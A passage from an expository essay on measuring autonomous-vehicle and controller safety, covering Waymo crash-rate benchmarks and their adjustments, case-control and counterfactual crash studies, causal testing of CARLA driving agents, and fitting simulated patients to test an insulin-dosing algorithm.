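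Adjusting for place takes more work. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a Waymo study, divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell they estimated a human crash rate from 2022 police records and road traffic counts, and then weighted the cells by 21.9 million Waymo miles. In San Francisco, the human rate of police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, it rose from 4.31 to 4.91. The ratios of adjusted to unadjusted benchmark, with 90% intervals, were:

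| Area | Police-reported | Any injury | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.38 (1.35–1.41) | 1.38 (1.34–1.42) | 1.47 (1.32–1.65) | 1.10 (0.88–1.34) |
| Phoenix | 1.14 (1.13–1.16) | 1.19 (1.16–1.22) | 1.20 (1.11–1.28) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |
| Los Angeles | 1.21 (1.18–1.24) | 1.34 (1.30–1.37) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) | 0.93 (0.72–1.15) |

Most of the ratios are above 1 because Waymo's passengers want to go to busy districts, where human drivers crash more. The ratio was below 1 for Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco, which it drove mainly in the quieter Sunset neighbourhood. An unadjusted comparison would have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later, even with no change in how the cars drove.

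The hub uses the same adjustment, as does *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. The adjustment favours Waymo, but the result does not depend on it. The hub reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, and if the ratio of 1.38 still holds, the reduction would be about 86% without the adjustment.

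The hub does not adjust for time of day because the public traffic data are annual averages. Chen and colleagues could estimate the effect of time of day only in San Francisco, using traffic data from 2016. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles there between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. In those hours, human drivers had police-reported crashes at 1.25 times their usual rate. Weighting the benchmark by Waymo's hours raised it by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment. It lowered the benchmark for fatal crashes by 2%, which is well within the margin of error.

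In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since built benchmarks by hour and weekday from a new source of human mileage. Waymo (2026) also reports a comparison over 127 million miles that matches place, day and hour together. In it, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and 53% of that reduction was between 8 pm and 4 am. The reduction is 2.8 crashes per million miles, close to the hub's 3.1, although the mix of cities changed between the two comparisons. Feng Guo, a Virginia Tech statistician quoted in Autonomous Vehicle International, considers this kind of matching necessary for a meaningful assessment.

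The type of vehicle counted matters less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues count only passenger vehicles, while Teoh and colleagues count all vehicles, reasoning that passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles. Vehicle age is more contentious. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that the human average includes very old cars without modern safety technology. A study by Swiss Re and Waymo, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), addresses this objection using liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with driver assistance.

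Whether to adjust for vehicle age depends on what the comparison is for. The benchmark should include older cars if a city wants to know how robotaxis change its present traffic, but exclude them if an engineer wants to know whether the software drives better than a person would in the same car.

### What counts as a crash

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under a Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any contact, so even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park could count. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Police records of human crashes contain few such events, so comparing the raw totals would be badly biased against the driverless fleet. The hub therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments.

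People also fail to report some injury crashes, about 32% of them by NHTSA's estimate. If that estimate is right, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68). The hub raises its injury benchmark by that factor. The estimate is national, so it may be wrong for a given city, and it has no confidence interval. Without the correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. The airbag comparison has no such correction and also puts Waymo's rate 82% lower.

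A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. If it were compared with the rate for crashes, a fleet exactly as good as human drivers would look almost 80% worse.

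In 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, the Waymo car was empty. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers. Part of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people in the car. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car. It also argues that empty seats probably explain little, because airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied and the reduction in airbag crashes is similar.

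An empty car is a consequence of automation and lies on a causal path from X to Y, so adjusting for it would remove a real part of the effect. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer people exposed may benefit the population, but add that robotaxis could cancel this benefit by increasing traffic. An analyst interested only in driving skill would still want to exclude the effect of empty cars.

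### The insurers' estimate

Teoh and colleagues judged which of the driverless cars' crashes would have been reported to the police, instead of correcting human records for unreported crashes. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company's name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes and counted both, which makes the driverless cars look less safe than counting only "yes" would.

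This standard is subjective, but the ratings can be checked against police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes rated "yes", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 16% of the rest. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Its 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. The ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), or 68% fewer crashes per mile.

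The human figure weights the four cities by how much people drive in each. Weighting the study's city rates by Waymo's mileage instead gives a benchmark of about 3.84 and a reduction of 67%, so the pooling distorts the result little. The choice of area within a city matters much more. Teoh and colleagues find a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where they put the human rate for 2022 at 2.55 police-reported crashes per million miles. Chen and colleagues' unadjusted figure for the same year is 5.86. The two studies nearly agree for Phoenix, at 4.21 and 4.31.

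The most likely explanation is geography. Chen and colleagues use San Francisco County, which is the dense city itself, while Teoh and colleagues use the larger census-defined urban area around it. California's crash records also often lack coordinates, so the IIHS researchers had to match place names to maps. Waymo's rate of 1.56 in the IIHS data for San Francisco is 35% below the IIHS benchmark but 81% below Chen and colleagues' location-weighted benchmark of 8.08. Both comparisons favour Waymo, and the second better reflects where its cars drove. Still, the percentage for San Francisco depends largely on the benchmark. The hub's percentages also depend largely on the benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 across cities, while Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86.

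For a hidden confounder to explain the overall result, people would have to crash 2.5 times less often on Waymo's miles than on the benchmark's miles, even at the upper end of the interval. The known differences in place and hour mostly make Waymo's miles riskier, but other differences have not been measured. Waymo's cars do not operate in the heaviest rain or fog, and a robotaxi might also take easier streets than a human driver within the same cell. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can tell whether Waymo drives more on slow streets or just crashes more often there. A difference in streets could plausibly explain some of the reduction in severe injuries, but it would be surprising if it explained a threefold difference in all crashes.

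Teoh and colleagues point out that a fleet with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that the average is the right standard for measuring the effect on present traffic, and that the mileage of sober, attentive drivers is unknown. To judge how well its cars avoid collisions, however, the company uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the conflict.

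The hub also pools data from every software version since the service began, whereas a safety case has to support the next version. Waymo says that it approves releases through a separate safety framework and safety case, and uses the crash data to check this process afterwards. That seems reasonable, but it means that the 271 million miles of data support a new version only if it resembles the old ones in the ways that affect safety.

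Results for one company don't transfer to another. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, who work on similar streets. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, and its competitor Cruise's was significantly higher. Most companies can't be compared this way because they don't have to publish their mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

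### Crashes compared with other crashes

Some researchers study only crashes, so they don't need mileage data. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 crashes of automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars. The matched crashes happened at the same or a similar location, on the same type of road, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. They then used a regression to estimate which features distinguish automated crashes from human ones within each matched group.

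Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated cars are generally safer in most scenarios, but that their crashes happen 5.25 times as often at dawn or dusk. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 1.99 for turning (1.42 to 2.78). It was 0.34 for rain and 0.46 for rear-end crashes.

The study can't support either conclusion. In an ordinary case-control study, the cases have a disease and the controls do not. Here the cases and controls have all crashed, so the odds ratios describe only the mix of crashes. Suppose, in another invented example, that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, five of them at dusk, and a driverless fleet has 20 over the same distance, four of them at dusk. The odds ratio for dusk is (4/16)/(5/95) = 4.75, although the fleet has fewer crashes both at dusk and overall, because its other crashes are reduced by a larger proportion.

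Matching makes the automated and human crashes similar in place and time, but it does not add data on miles driven without a crash. Matching on the time of day also removes most of the variation in daylight, so the estimate for dusk depends on the few matched groups in which lighting still differs. The regression also includes crash type and severity, which partly result from whether a human or an automated system was driving.

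Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, also compares crash types, but says the method cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often. Jang used a language model to sort the operators' accounts into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. The turning result is not directly comparable with Abdel-Aty and Ding's, which appears to conflict with it, because Jang separates kinds of turn and includes only driverless operation.

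Crash rates can resolve some of these ambiguities. The hub lists 15 injury crashes at intersections between Waymo cars and other vehicles, where the benchmark predicts 404, so intersections look like a strength of Waymo's system. In 79% of the rear-end crashes that Abdel-Aty and Ding counted between automated and human-driven cars, the human-driven car struck the automated one. Per mile, Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, though the interval just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the suspicion that automated cars brake in ways that surprise people. Waymo's cars are the ones struck in a large share of their rear-end crashes mainly because they strike others 91% less often than human drivers do.

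Jang's work also shows two weaknesses in the federal records that affect every study of this kind. First, a tow is a poor sign of a severe crash, because companies collect a car that cannot resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Second, the operators write the crash accounts. In 26 crashes the recorded contact points show that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the language model, given only the company's text, identified this in seven.

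### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Deaths are still too rare for their rates to be informative, so Waymo does not report them separately. The company has instead reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. For each crash, engineers estimate from the records how each party moved before the collision, then replace one driver with Waymo's learned system and simulate the counterfactual outcome.

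Each crash can yield two tests. The system replaces the initiator, whose action started the conflict, in one test and the responder, who had to react, in the other. Waymo reports that its system avoided 100% of the fatal crashes as initiator and 82% as responder.

The first result is limited evidence of driving skill. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start a conflict by speeding or running a light, so almost any system that obeys traffic law would pass such a test. The result does show that obeying the law would have been enough in those cases. The second result is better evidence of skill, because someone else creates the danger and the system has to notice it and respond in time.

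Both results depend on what the other people in the simulation do. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), which also starts from recorded crashes, the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the automated car does. This can make the system look worse than it is, since a real driver might have braked. It can also hide crashes that the system would cause. If the system stops suddenly to avoid one car, a real driver behind might hit it, but a simulated one on a fixed path may pass harmlessly or not exist at all. Simulating drivers who react avoids the fixed path but requires a model of human behaviour, which is the least trustworthy part of a simulator.

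The result also depends on when the simulation switches drivers. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts its simulations only one reaction time before the failure, because an earlier restart could change the whole course of events. But after a late switch, the new driver starts in a situation that the old one created. A cautious driver might have slowed down a block earlier, and if it had driven the whole trip, it would probably have been somewhere else when the crash occurred. No switch time is simply correct, so published results should include the one used.

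Another problem is that Waymo's staff carried out both the simulations and the main benchmark studies, so the company is judging its own product. Outsiders can recalculate the crash rates because Waymo publishes the underlying counts and mileage. Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own benchmark, although they too relied on Waymo's mileage. The simulations are harder to check because outsiders would need the driving software. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing and reconstructing the crashes itself, so that the company supplies only the driving software.

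Independence would not cure the selection of cases, however. Every crash in the sample is one that a human driver failed to avoid. Let Y(h) be 1 if a situation ends in a fatal crash with a human driver and 0 if it does not, and let Y(w) be the same for the learned driver. The simulation estimates P(Y(w) = 0 | Y(h) = 1), the share of human crashes that the system avoids. The overall change in risk is

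P(Y(h) = 1) − P(Y(w) = 1) = P(Y(h) = 1, Y(w) = 0) − P(Y(h) = 0, Y(w) = 1)

The last term covers crashes that only the learned driver would have, which are absent from any collection of human crashes. If a system avoided 90 of 100 fatal crashes but caused 30 new ones, the true reduction would be 60%, and the simulation would still show 90%.

Driverless cars sometimes cause new kinds of harm. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Developers can look for such failures by testing more widely. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe tests of conflicts that other road users start in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, but concede that the number of possible scenarios may be infinite. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall and colleagues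 (2020) added simulated collisions to the real ones from 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. Because this method starts from ordinary driving, it can reveal new failures that a sample of human crashes would not include.

Crash rates reflect both the crashes that driverless cars avoid and the new ones they get into, so with enough miles the rates will measure the net effect, which the simulations cannot. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles, human drivers would have been in roughly six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo has driven.

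## Trained driving agents tested in a simulator from uncontrolled runs

Crash rates become informative only after a fleet has driven millions of miles. Before that, developers can test driving software in a simulator, but they can't control everything that happens in a run. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) therefore analysed runs of the CARLA driving simulator much as epidemiologists analyse patient records.

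CARLA moves its pedestrians at random, even in runs that start from the same random seed. It can't place a pedestrian where another is already standing, so a run may contain fewer than the tester requested, and by default it doesn't log how many it placed. A tester could repeat each run to average out the randomness, but runs in the study took about 13 minutes on average, and the longest took over two hours for a few minutes of simulated driving. Reusing runs recorded for another purpose takes much less time, but those runs can have the same confounding and gaps as any operating record.

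### From a graph to a test result

The method is causal testing, introduced in *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022), and it has four steps. First, the tester draws a causal graph of the relevant inputs, outputs and internal variables, including any that the logs omit. Second, the tester collects runs. These may already exist and need not be controlled, but positivity still applies, so they must include every setting of interest. Third, the tester writes test cases, each of which names a cause X, an outcome Y and the effect E that X should have on Y if the system works as intended. E may be a number, a direction or zero.

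In the last step, software searches the graph for back-door paths and selects variables for adjustment (identification). It then uses the runs to estimate the effect of X on Y with a 95% interval, usually by regression (estimation), and compares the result with E (comparison). If E is zero, the test fails when the interval excludes zero. This rule is risky with a small set of runs, because the interval is then wide and the test passes easily. It would be safer to require the whole interval to lie close to zero.

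Foster and colleagues tested two driving systems, TCP and CARLA Garage, the highest-ranked systems on the public CARLA leaderboard whose code could be reused. Each system includes two agents. The privileged agent has direct access to the simulator's internal state, such as the road layout and the positions of other road users. The trained agent learned from data that a privileged agent collected, and drives from sensor data such as camera images. The researchers used the driving scenarios supplied with each system, 300 for TCP and 132 for Garage, with two cars and two versions of CARLA, and stopped each run at the first infraction. If they ran every combination once, they made about 3,500 runs, which would take about a month of computing at 13 minutes each. They used the same runs to test three requirements.

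### Correct penalties that looked faulty

The first requirement concerns the simulator's scoring. The leaderboard calculates

driving score = penalty × completion × (1 − share of route outside the lane)

where completion is the share of the route that the agent finished, and the penalty is a factor such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle or 1.00 for no infraction. Foster and colleagues took completion as the cause and the driving score as the outcome. The expected effect is then the published penalty. The type of infraction affects both completion and score, so it is a confounder, and they analysed each type separately.

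Driving outside the lane causes a different problem. It changes how much each additional stretch of completed route is worth, which is an example of effect modification: the effect of X on Y depends on a third variable Z. A regression can represent this with a product term, as in

Y = aX + bZ + cXZ + d

where raising X by one unit changes Y by a + cZ. Without the product, the regression has to assign the same effect to X at every value of Z.

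With the interaction included, every penalty the runs could test matched its published value to three decimal places. Without it, two tests of the trained Garage agent failed. The estimated penalty was 0.54 instead of 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.48 instead of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, although the simulator had scored both correctly. The privileged agents never left their lane, so their results were the same with or without the interaction.

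Two invented runs show how this happens. Both end in a collision with a vehicle. One car completes 40% of its route without leaving the lane and scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other completes 80%, spends a tenth of the route outside the lane and scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432. A line through the two scores, plotted against route completion, has a slope of 0.192/0.4 = 0.48 instead of 0.6, so the collision penalty looks too severe.

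The test is more useful for illustrating effect modification than for checking a scoring formula. The researchers had data on every quantity in the formula, so they could have calculated the penalty directly by dividing each score by the other two factors. The privileged agents never hit a pedestrian, so no analysis of their runs could estimate the penalty for hitting one.

### The same agents in another car

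The second requirement is that changing the car should not affect infractions, just as people are expected to cope with a new car. Only this requirement of the three concerns the quality of the driving. Foster and colleagues compared the default car, a Lincoln MKZ, with a BMW Isetta. They measured infractions by the penalty factor, so a negative effect means worse driving in the BMW.

| Agent | Effect of the BMW, all runs | Effect when no route had both cars |
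|---|---|---|
| TCP, trained | −0.111 (−0.131 to −0.092) | −0.115 (−0.143 to −0.087) |
| Garage, trained | −0.112 (−0.135 to −0.089) | −0.102 (−0.133 to −0.070) |
| TCP, privileged | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) | 0.018 (0.005 to 0.031) |
| Garage, privileged | 0.006 (−0.003 to 0.015) | 0.003 (−0.010 to 0.016) |

Both trained agents drove clearly worse in the BMW Isetta. An infraction lowers the penalty factor by between 0.3 (a red light) and 0.5 (a pedestrian). If the change of car only turned clean runs into runs with one infraction, an effect of −0.11 would mean between 22 and 37 more infractions per hundred runs. That is a large deterioration, but the comparison is extreme because the Isetta is a tiny bubble car from the 1950s. The agents had trained only in the Lincoln, and the scenarios were part of their training data. The estimates therefore don't measure the difference between two ordinary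 saloons or on unfamiliar roads.

The tester chooses the car, so nothing in the graph confounds the car's effect. With all the runs, the analysis amounts to an ordinary controlled comparison, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge. To imitate less controlled data, they repeated the analysis using the first half of the scenarios for the Lincoln and the second half for the BMW. The estimates barely changed, and all four test results stayed the same.

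This result is encouraging, but it depended on the two halves being about equally difficult. Splitting the data this way makes the route determine the car, so if the second half had contained harder routes, the BMW would have looked worse than it was. The graph drawn for the original runs has no arrow from route to car, so it would not have shown this problem. A graph has to describe how the data were produced as well as how the software works.

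The privileged agents are useful for comparison because they didn't learn to drive from data and should manage any car equally well. The Garage agent passed, with an interval narrow enough to exclude all but a small effect. The privileged TCP agent unexpectedly did slightly better in the BMW. The researchers inspected the scenarios and found that some placed the car where it was already committing an infraction, for example just in front of a red light. The smaller BMW avoided this more often. The car therefore affected the number of infractions through its length at the starting position, not through the driving. A correct causal estimate can thus be a poor measure of the component under test. If the trained TCP agent started from the same positions, its true loss of driving quality in the BMW is probably a little larger than the estimate.

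### Simulator speed and an instrumental variable

The third requirement is that a newer version of CARLA should not run more slowly. The quantity of interest is b, the real time needed to simulate one second of driving. The cause is the simulated duration of a run, and the outcome is its real duration. Traffic confounds the relation because a crowded road makes the journey longer and also gives the computer more to calculate. CARLA doesn't log the amount of traffic, so an analyst working from ordinary logs can't adjust for it.

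An instrumental variable offers a way around a hidden confounder. It is a variable that affects the cause but is unrelated to the confounder and has no other route to the outcome. Foster and colleagues used the length of the route. Let L be route length, S simulated time, R real time and U the unrecorded traffic. Leaving out constants and random noise, suppose that

S = aL + cU

R = bS + dU

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

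R = abL + (bc + d)U

Traffic is unrelated to route length, so regressing R on L estimates ab, and regressing S on L estimates a. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives an estimate of b, even if U is unknown. For example, if an extra 100 metres of route adds 20 seconds of simulated time and 90 seconds of real time, each simulated second adds 4.5 real seconds.

The derivation requires that route length and traffic have no common cause and don't affect each other. It also requires that longer routes take more simulated time, which is easy to check in the data. Route length must affect real time only through simulated time, and this would fail if, say, longer routes took longer to load. Finally, the relationships must be linear, which the researchers considered plausible but couldn't confirm.

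To check the answer, they modified TCP so that they could vary and record the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, and worked out the numbers for Garage from its code. They could then adjust for traffic directly. The estimates, in real seconds per simulated second, were:

| Agent | Instrument, old version | Instrument, new version | Full adjustment, old version | Full adjustment, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
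| TCP, trained | 4.47 | 6.83 | 4.52 | 6.68 |
| TCP, privileged | 3.89 | 6.31 | 3.84 | 6.18 |
| Garage, trained | 6.41 | 8.52 | 6.78 | 9.01 |
| Garage, privileged | 7.75 | 8.38 | 7.16 | 7.81 |

The instrument showed that the new version was slower for all four agents. Full adjustment gave the same result for three, but the privileged Garage agent passed because the intervals for the two versions overlapped slightly. Overlap is a poor test, however. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for their difference is about 0.15 to 1.15 seconds, which excludes zero. The simulator therefore seems to have slowed down for every agent, by 9% to 61% on the fully adjusted figures. Foster and colleagues did not look for the cause, but suggest either an unintended fault or a change that the developers left out of the release notes.

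Ignoring traffic gave estimates within 0.006 of full adjustment, while estimates from the instrument were off by between 0.05 and 0.59. (The paper reports a median error of 0.31 for the instrument, but the median calculated from its printed estimates is 0.26.) Traffic was a weak confounder in these runs, so the instrument added more error than the bias it corrected. An analyst with only the ordinary logs would not have known this, and with stronger confounding the instrument could have been more accurate than ignoring traffic.

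Some of the disagreement is too large to be chance. For the trained Garage agent, the intervals from the instrument and from full adjustment don't overlap in either version. Garage always requests 120 vehicles and at most one pedestrian, so traffic can hardly explain the gap, and at least one of the two analyses must rest on a false assumption. Full adjustment is also an imperfect standard, because its regression only adds a fixed amount of time for each vehicle and pedestrian. More traffic should make every simulated second slower to compute, which is another case of effect modification.

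### A learned graph that searches for failures

In *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024) use a causal graph to decide which runs to try next, whereas causal testing evaluates runs that already exist. Their method, CART (Causal-Reasoning-driven Testing), comes from the University of Naples Federico II and learns the graph from earlier tests, so nobody has to draw one.

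CART tests Pylot, a driving system built on neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. Each test sets sixteen inputs, including road type, weather, target speed and nearby vehicles, and checks for violations of six requirements, such as keeping to the lane and not hitting pedestrians. CART starts from a database of completed tests and fits a graph with an equation for each variable. It then takes one of the most promising tests so far, selects an input and uses the model to predict the outcome under do(x) for each value of that input. Half the time it selects the input with the most arrows to the outcomes, and otherwise it selects one at random to keep the search from becoming too narrow. It runs only the test with the worst predicted outcome, adds the result to the database and fits the graph again. Choosing a test takes about seven seconds, compared with nine minutes to run one.

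The main method used for comparison, SAMOTA, also predicts which tests will fail, but it uses ordinary machine-learning models. In each of two experiments, each method had 20 two-hour sessions, each long enough for about a dozen runs. One experiment counted how many of the six requirements were violated at least once in a session, and the other counted all violations.

| Method | Initial tests | Median requirements violated | Mean violations per session |
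|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 100 | 3 | 13.65 |
| CART | 39 | 2 | 10.95 |
| SAMOTA | 100 | 2 | 8.80 |
| SAMOTA | 39 | 2 | 9.45 |
| Random | none | 2 | 5.25 |

With 100 initial tests, CART found significantly more violations than SAMOTA. It also led to violations of more requirements, but that difference was just short of significant (p = 0.055). With 39 initial tests, the two methods did not differ significantly. No method made Pylot violate the pedestrian requirement, but this is weak evidence of safety because each session could run so few tests.

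It is less clear that causal reasoning produced the improvement. CART's predictions had an error of about 5%, compared with 15% for SAMOTA, but SAMOTA was slightly better at ranking tests from most to least dangerous, which is arguably what a search needs. The two methods also search differently, and the paper doesn't report a version of CART that replaces the graph with a purely correlational model. Confounding should be minor anyway when a computer chooses the initial inputs at random. Giamattei and colleagues point to an arrow from road type to target speed in their learned graph and treat road type as a confounder. But the tester sets both inputs, so the arrow more likely reflects how the search selected its tests, or chance.

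A newer method, Causal-Fuzzer, estimates how much each surrounding vehicle affects the tested car and focuses on changing those with the most influence. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that it needed an average of 32.1 scenarios to find its first critical one in Baidu's Apollo driving system, compared with 71.5 for the best alternative. Its score for the diversity of violations was also higher, at 98.4 against 42.4, though the paper defines diversity by the same kind of graph that guides the search. Causal estimates can also help to remove unnecessary steps from a test after a search has found a failure, as Foster, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) have done for an artificial pancreas and a water treatment plant.

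None of these searches can estimate how often a system fails in ordinary driving, because they select tests that are likely to fail.

### When the graph is wrong

*Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) reviews 27 studies and lists wrong graphs and untested assumptions among the recurring problems. In *Metamorphic Testing with Causal Graphs* (2023), Clark, Foster and colleagues measured how much a wrong graph reduces a testing method's ability to find faults. They generated 1,440 artificial programs with known causal graphs, added faults that created or removed a causal relation, and then ran their testing method with incorrect graphs. The share of faults the method found fell roughly in proportion to the number of wrong arrows.

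Missing arrows did more harm than extra ones in these experiments, because a missing arrow could remove a variable that the analysis needed, whereas an extra arrow usually only led to an unnecessary adjustment. A tester who is unsure about an arrow should therefore generally keep it, provided its direction is clear. The experiments probably understate the danger for recorded runs, because the testers could set every variable in the artificial programs directly.

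Clark and colleagues also tried the method on real software and found that a failed test may expose a mistake in the graph instead of a bug in the program. Someone then has to find the cause, which may be neither, as with the badly placed starting positions in TCP's scenarios.

Learning the graph from data saves the work of drawing it, but the graph can still be wrong. In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) applied four graph-learning algorithms to 23 software-engineering datasets. Small changes, such as dropping a tenth of the data or moving to the next release, typically altered more than half of the arrows. In one project, longer code caused bugs in the graph learned from one release, but the arrow was reversed in the graph from another. None of the data came from driving tests, and CART did learn the same graph from 150 initial tests as from 100. Giamattei and colleagues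 also found that five learning algorithms predicted test results about equally well. This doesn't show that any of the learned graphs was right, because different graphs can make equally good predictions.

Foster and colleagues' more basic objection to learned graphs is that they describe the system as it is, including its faults. If changing the car affects infractions, a graph learned from the runs should contain an arrow from car to infractions, and a test derived from that graph would count the effect as correct instead of reporting it. People therefore have to provide the graph of what the system is supposed to do.

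An error in the graph also has different consequences in the two uses. CART runs every test it proposes before counting a failure, so a bad graph mostly wastes simulator time. In causal testing, the graph determines what the estimate means, so a missing confounder can cause a failure to be reported as a pass, and further runs are unlikely to correct the error.

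## Insulin dosing and water treatment: testing controllers on simulated patients and plants

CARLA comes with roads, cars and weather, so a tester only has to connect the driving software. A tester of an automatic insulin pump first needs a simulated patient, and one general patient is not enough because people respond to insulin so differently. Researchers in Sheffield built such patients from the records of people with diabetes and used them to test the dosing algorithm of OpenAPS, an open-source project. Programmers wrote the algorithm's rules by hand, but the patient model is fitted to data, so this case is about testing a controller with a model fitted to observational records.

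### The artificial pancreas

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas partly makes up for this. A sensor on the body measures glucose, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose from the readings, recent meals and earlier doses, and a pump delivers it. Each dose then affects later readings.

Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) and too little causes hyperglycaemia (high blood glucose). Severe cases of either can be fatal. The usual safe range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The OpenAPS algorithm, oref0, has 47 settings, of which users commonly change 13. One of these is the glucose target, the level the algorithm tries to maintain.

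It would be unethical to find the limits of a safe target by trying unsafe ones on patients. Even approved devices can malfunction. *Configuration Testing of an Artificial Pancreas System Using a Digital Twin* (Somers, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2025) cites an insulin pump that misread an entry and delivered 100 times the expected dose.

### Fitting a patient to two hours of records

The patient model is a set of differential equations adapted from an earlier model of healthy people. The most important one describes how blood glucose G changes over time:

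dG/dt = −(a + bI)G + P + F

Here I is the amount of insulin in the body, P is the glucose the liver releases and F is the glucose from food. The constant a is the rate at which glucose leaves the blood without insulin, and b is the person's insulin sensitivity. Other equations describe how food moves through the stomach and small intestine and how insulin breaks down. The model has 12 constants to fit.

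Somers and colleagues fitted them with a genetic algorithm, which starts from a set of candidate values, keeps the best and repeatedly combines and alters them. It ranks candidates by how closely their simulated glucose matches the recorded glucose, with a penalty for unnatural oscillations. The team fitted each record ten times because the search is partly random.

The records came from 156 volunteers who used OpenAPS and covered about 18 years in total. Only 2.37% of this data was usable, which left 930 four-hour records. Each fit needed two hours of data after a single recorded meal, with no recorded food in the two hours before it. The team also removed records that lacked glucose, insulin or carbohydrate data, had missing values, or contained physically impossible changes, such as a jump of more than 50 mg/dL in five minutes. Each simulated patient therefore represents one person after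 one isolated meal, so tests on these patients reveal little about days with frequent snacks or overlapping meals.

For 82.5% of the records, the root-mean-square error was below 20 mg/dL, and 92% of the simulated values were close enough to the recorded ones to lead to the correct treatment. Both figures measure how well the model reproduced the data used to fit it. To test prediction, Somers and colleagues took the better-fitting half of the records and continued each simulation for another two hours. The average error rose from 8.3 to 24.9 mg/dL. It stayed within their limit of 20 mg/dL for about 80 minutes.

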